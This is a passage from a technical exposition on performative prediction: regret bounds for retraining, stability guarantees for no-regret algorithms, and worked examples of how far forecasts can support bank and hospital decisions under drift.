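The gap follows the same recursion as forecast error, with the movement of the stable point as the new error in each slice. If the point moves by 0.01 per slice, the gap can reach 0.10 when $q=0.9$, but stays below 0.025 in the long run when $q=0.6$.

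Lee and Zrnic express the cost as regret, which is the total extra loss compared with deploying each slice's stable version. If a unit change in $\theta$ changes the loss by at most $L$, retraining's regret over $n$ slices satisfies

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{L}{1-q}\Big(\|\theta_1-\theta^{\mathrm{PS}}_1\|+\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\Delta_t\Big).$$

The regret stops growing once the stable point stops moving. If the stable point keeps moving by a fixed amount in each slice, the bound on the regret grows in proportion to the number of slices, regardless of how many people the institution scores.

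A larger unaffected share can therefore help or hurt. Lee and Zrnic simulated both cases with a model of credit applicants fitted to 1,500 records from a credit-scoring dataset. Some simulated applicants changed their features to get a better score, and the rest were unaffected. Retraining did better with a rapidly shrinking unaffected share when that group's average features changed at random in every round, but it did better with a share that remained large when those averages stayed fixed. Lee and Zrnic invented both the strategic response and the drift, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how real applicants behave.

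The model still ties $\mathcal D$ across deployments. It can represent growing reliance on a score if more doctors start using the score in the same way. For example, with $k=1.1$ among users, a fall in $\alpha_t$ from 27% to zero raises the overall $k$ from 0.8 to 1.1. But if doctors switch to a different treatment for high-risk patients, $\mathcal D$ changes. Lee and Zrnic note that one can define regret for any map that varies over time, but they leave the analysis of more general maps open. Forecasting with their model also requires predicting $\alpha_t$ and $P_t$.

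### A guarantee without a model of the response

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a result that requires no tying at all. The distribution $\mathcal D_t$ in round $t$ can depend in any way on all the versions deployed up to then. The institution must update its predictor with a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight for any sequence of data. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is an example if the loss is convex. For a bounded loss and $n$ rounds, the result is that, on average over the random data,

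$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D_t}[\ell(z;\theta_t)]\ \le\ \min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D_t}[\ell(z;\theta)]+\frac{R_n}{n},$$

where $R_n$ is the most by which the algorithm's total loss can exceed the best single model's. For gradient descent, $R_n/n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Farina and Perdomo discuss an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This could describe staff who step in whenever predicted risk exceeds 50% and always prevent the event. If the institution retrains only on the latest outcome, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and the squared error is 1 every time. If it starts from 0 and retrains on all past outcomes, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, and they approach 0.5. The squared error then approaches 0.25,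 the same as the error of the best constant prediction for this series.

But the event still happens in every other round. The theorem bounds average loss and doesn't imply that the population settles. The comparison also uses only the data that the deployed versions produced, so it doesn't show whether another version would have led to better outcomes. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier examples in which a stable solution has the highest possible loss once one counts its effect on the population.

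The best single model can be poor too. If a bank's default rate is 10% for five years and 30% for the next five, the best constant prediction is 20%, which is off by 10 percentage points every year. An institution can use this result to justify its updating method, but not to forecast next year's default rate.

The same argument shows that, for a fixed map, an institution can achieve stability on average by choosing one of the past versions of its predictor at random for each case, even if the population responds abruptly. This random choice also creates some overlap wherever the versions disagree.

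### How far ahead a forecast can support a decision

An analyst who wants to use a copied mechanism can calculate how long the resulting decision would survive plausible drift:

1. Choose the decision, and the forecast value at which it would change.
2. Set a range for how much each mechanism could change per slice.
3. Calculate the highest and lowest forecasts that this range allows at each horizon.
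4. Report the first slice in which the decision could change.

Suppose the bank from the start of this section will tighten lending if more than 15% of its customers are in arrears. The copied forecast is 10% in every month. If the true probabilities are never more than 2 percentage points above the copied ones, the share of customers in arrears stays below 14%, so the decision not to tighten lending stays the same at every horizon.

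Drift that accumulates is more dangerous. If both probabilities can rise by $\delta$ every month, they are $h\delta$ above the copy after $h$ months, and the largest forecast error follows

$$e_h=0.5\,e_{h-1}+h\delta,\qquad e_0=0.$$

| Largest rise per month, $\delta$ | Highest share in arrears after 3 months | First month in which it could exceed 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 10.9% | 14 |
| 0.5 points | 12.1% | 6 |
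| 1 point | 14.3% | 4 |

A bank that sets its lending policy six months ahead can therefore rely on the copied mechanism only if it can rule out a rise of half a point a month. It can reasonably use the same mechanism for a three-month plan even if it can't rule out a rise of a full point a month.

The hospital may be deciding whether to let retraining run automatically. If $k$ is estimated at 0.8 and can rise by 0.05 a year, it could reach 1 in four years, after which the analyst can no longer count on convergence. If the estimate is uncertain and $k$ may already be 0.9, it could reach 1 in two years. The hospital should report the shorter horizon, because the error in the original estimate adds to the drift.

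With more than two states, the worst case is less obvious, because raising one probability means lowering another. Škulj describes how to calculate it when each transition probability lies in a known interval. To find the highest probability of an outcome three slices ahead, the analyst works backwards. For each state in slice 2, a small linear programme finds the allowed probabilities that make the outcome most likely in slice 3. The analyst then maximises the expected value of these results one slice earlier, and repeats this step back to the present. The resulting bound also holds if the mechanism varies within its intervals from slice to slice. If drift accumulates, the analyst can widen the intervals at each step.

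The range of possible probabilities can grow quickly. In a three-state example, Škulj allows some transition probabilities to vary by as much as 34 percentage points. The probability of one state starts between 33% and 38%, and three steps later it is between 20% and 53%.

The hardest step is choosing the range for drift. The analyst can again use a multiple of the largest drift seen while the institution kept the same version. But when outcomes take years to observe, that range is out of date. The earlier subprime study counted defaults over two years, so the model's error on 2004 loans was fully visible only at the end of 2006. By then lenders had also issued the 2005 and 2006 loans, for which the errors were roughly two and three times as large.

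Planned changes, such as publishing the formula or doubling the loan attached to a score, need separate scenarios. In Colombia, a forecast range based on the years before officials received the formula would have been far too narrow to cover the manipulation that followed.
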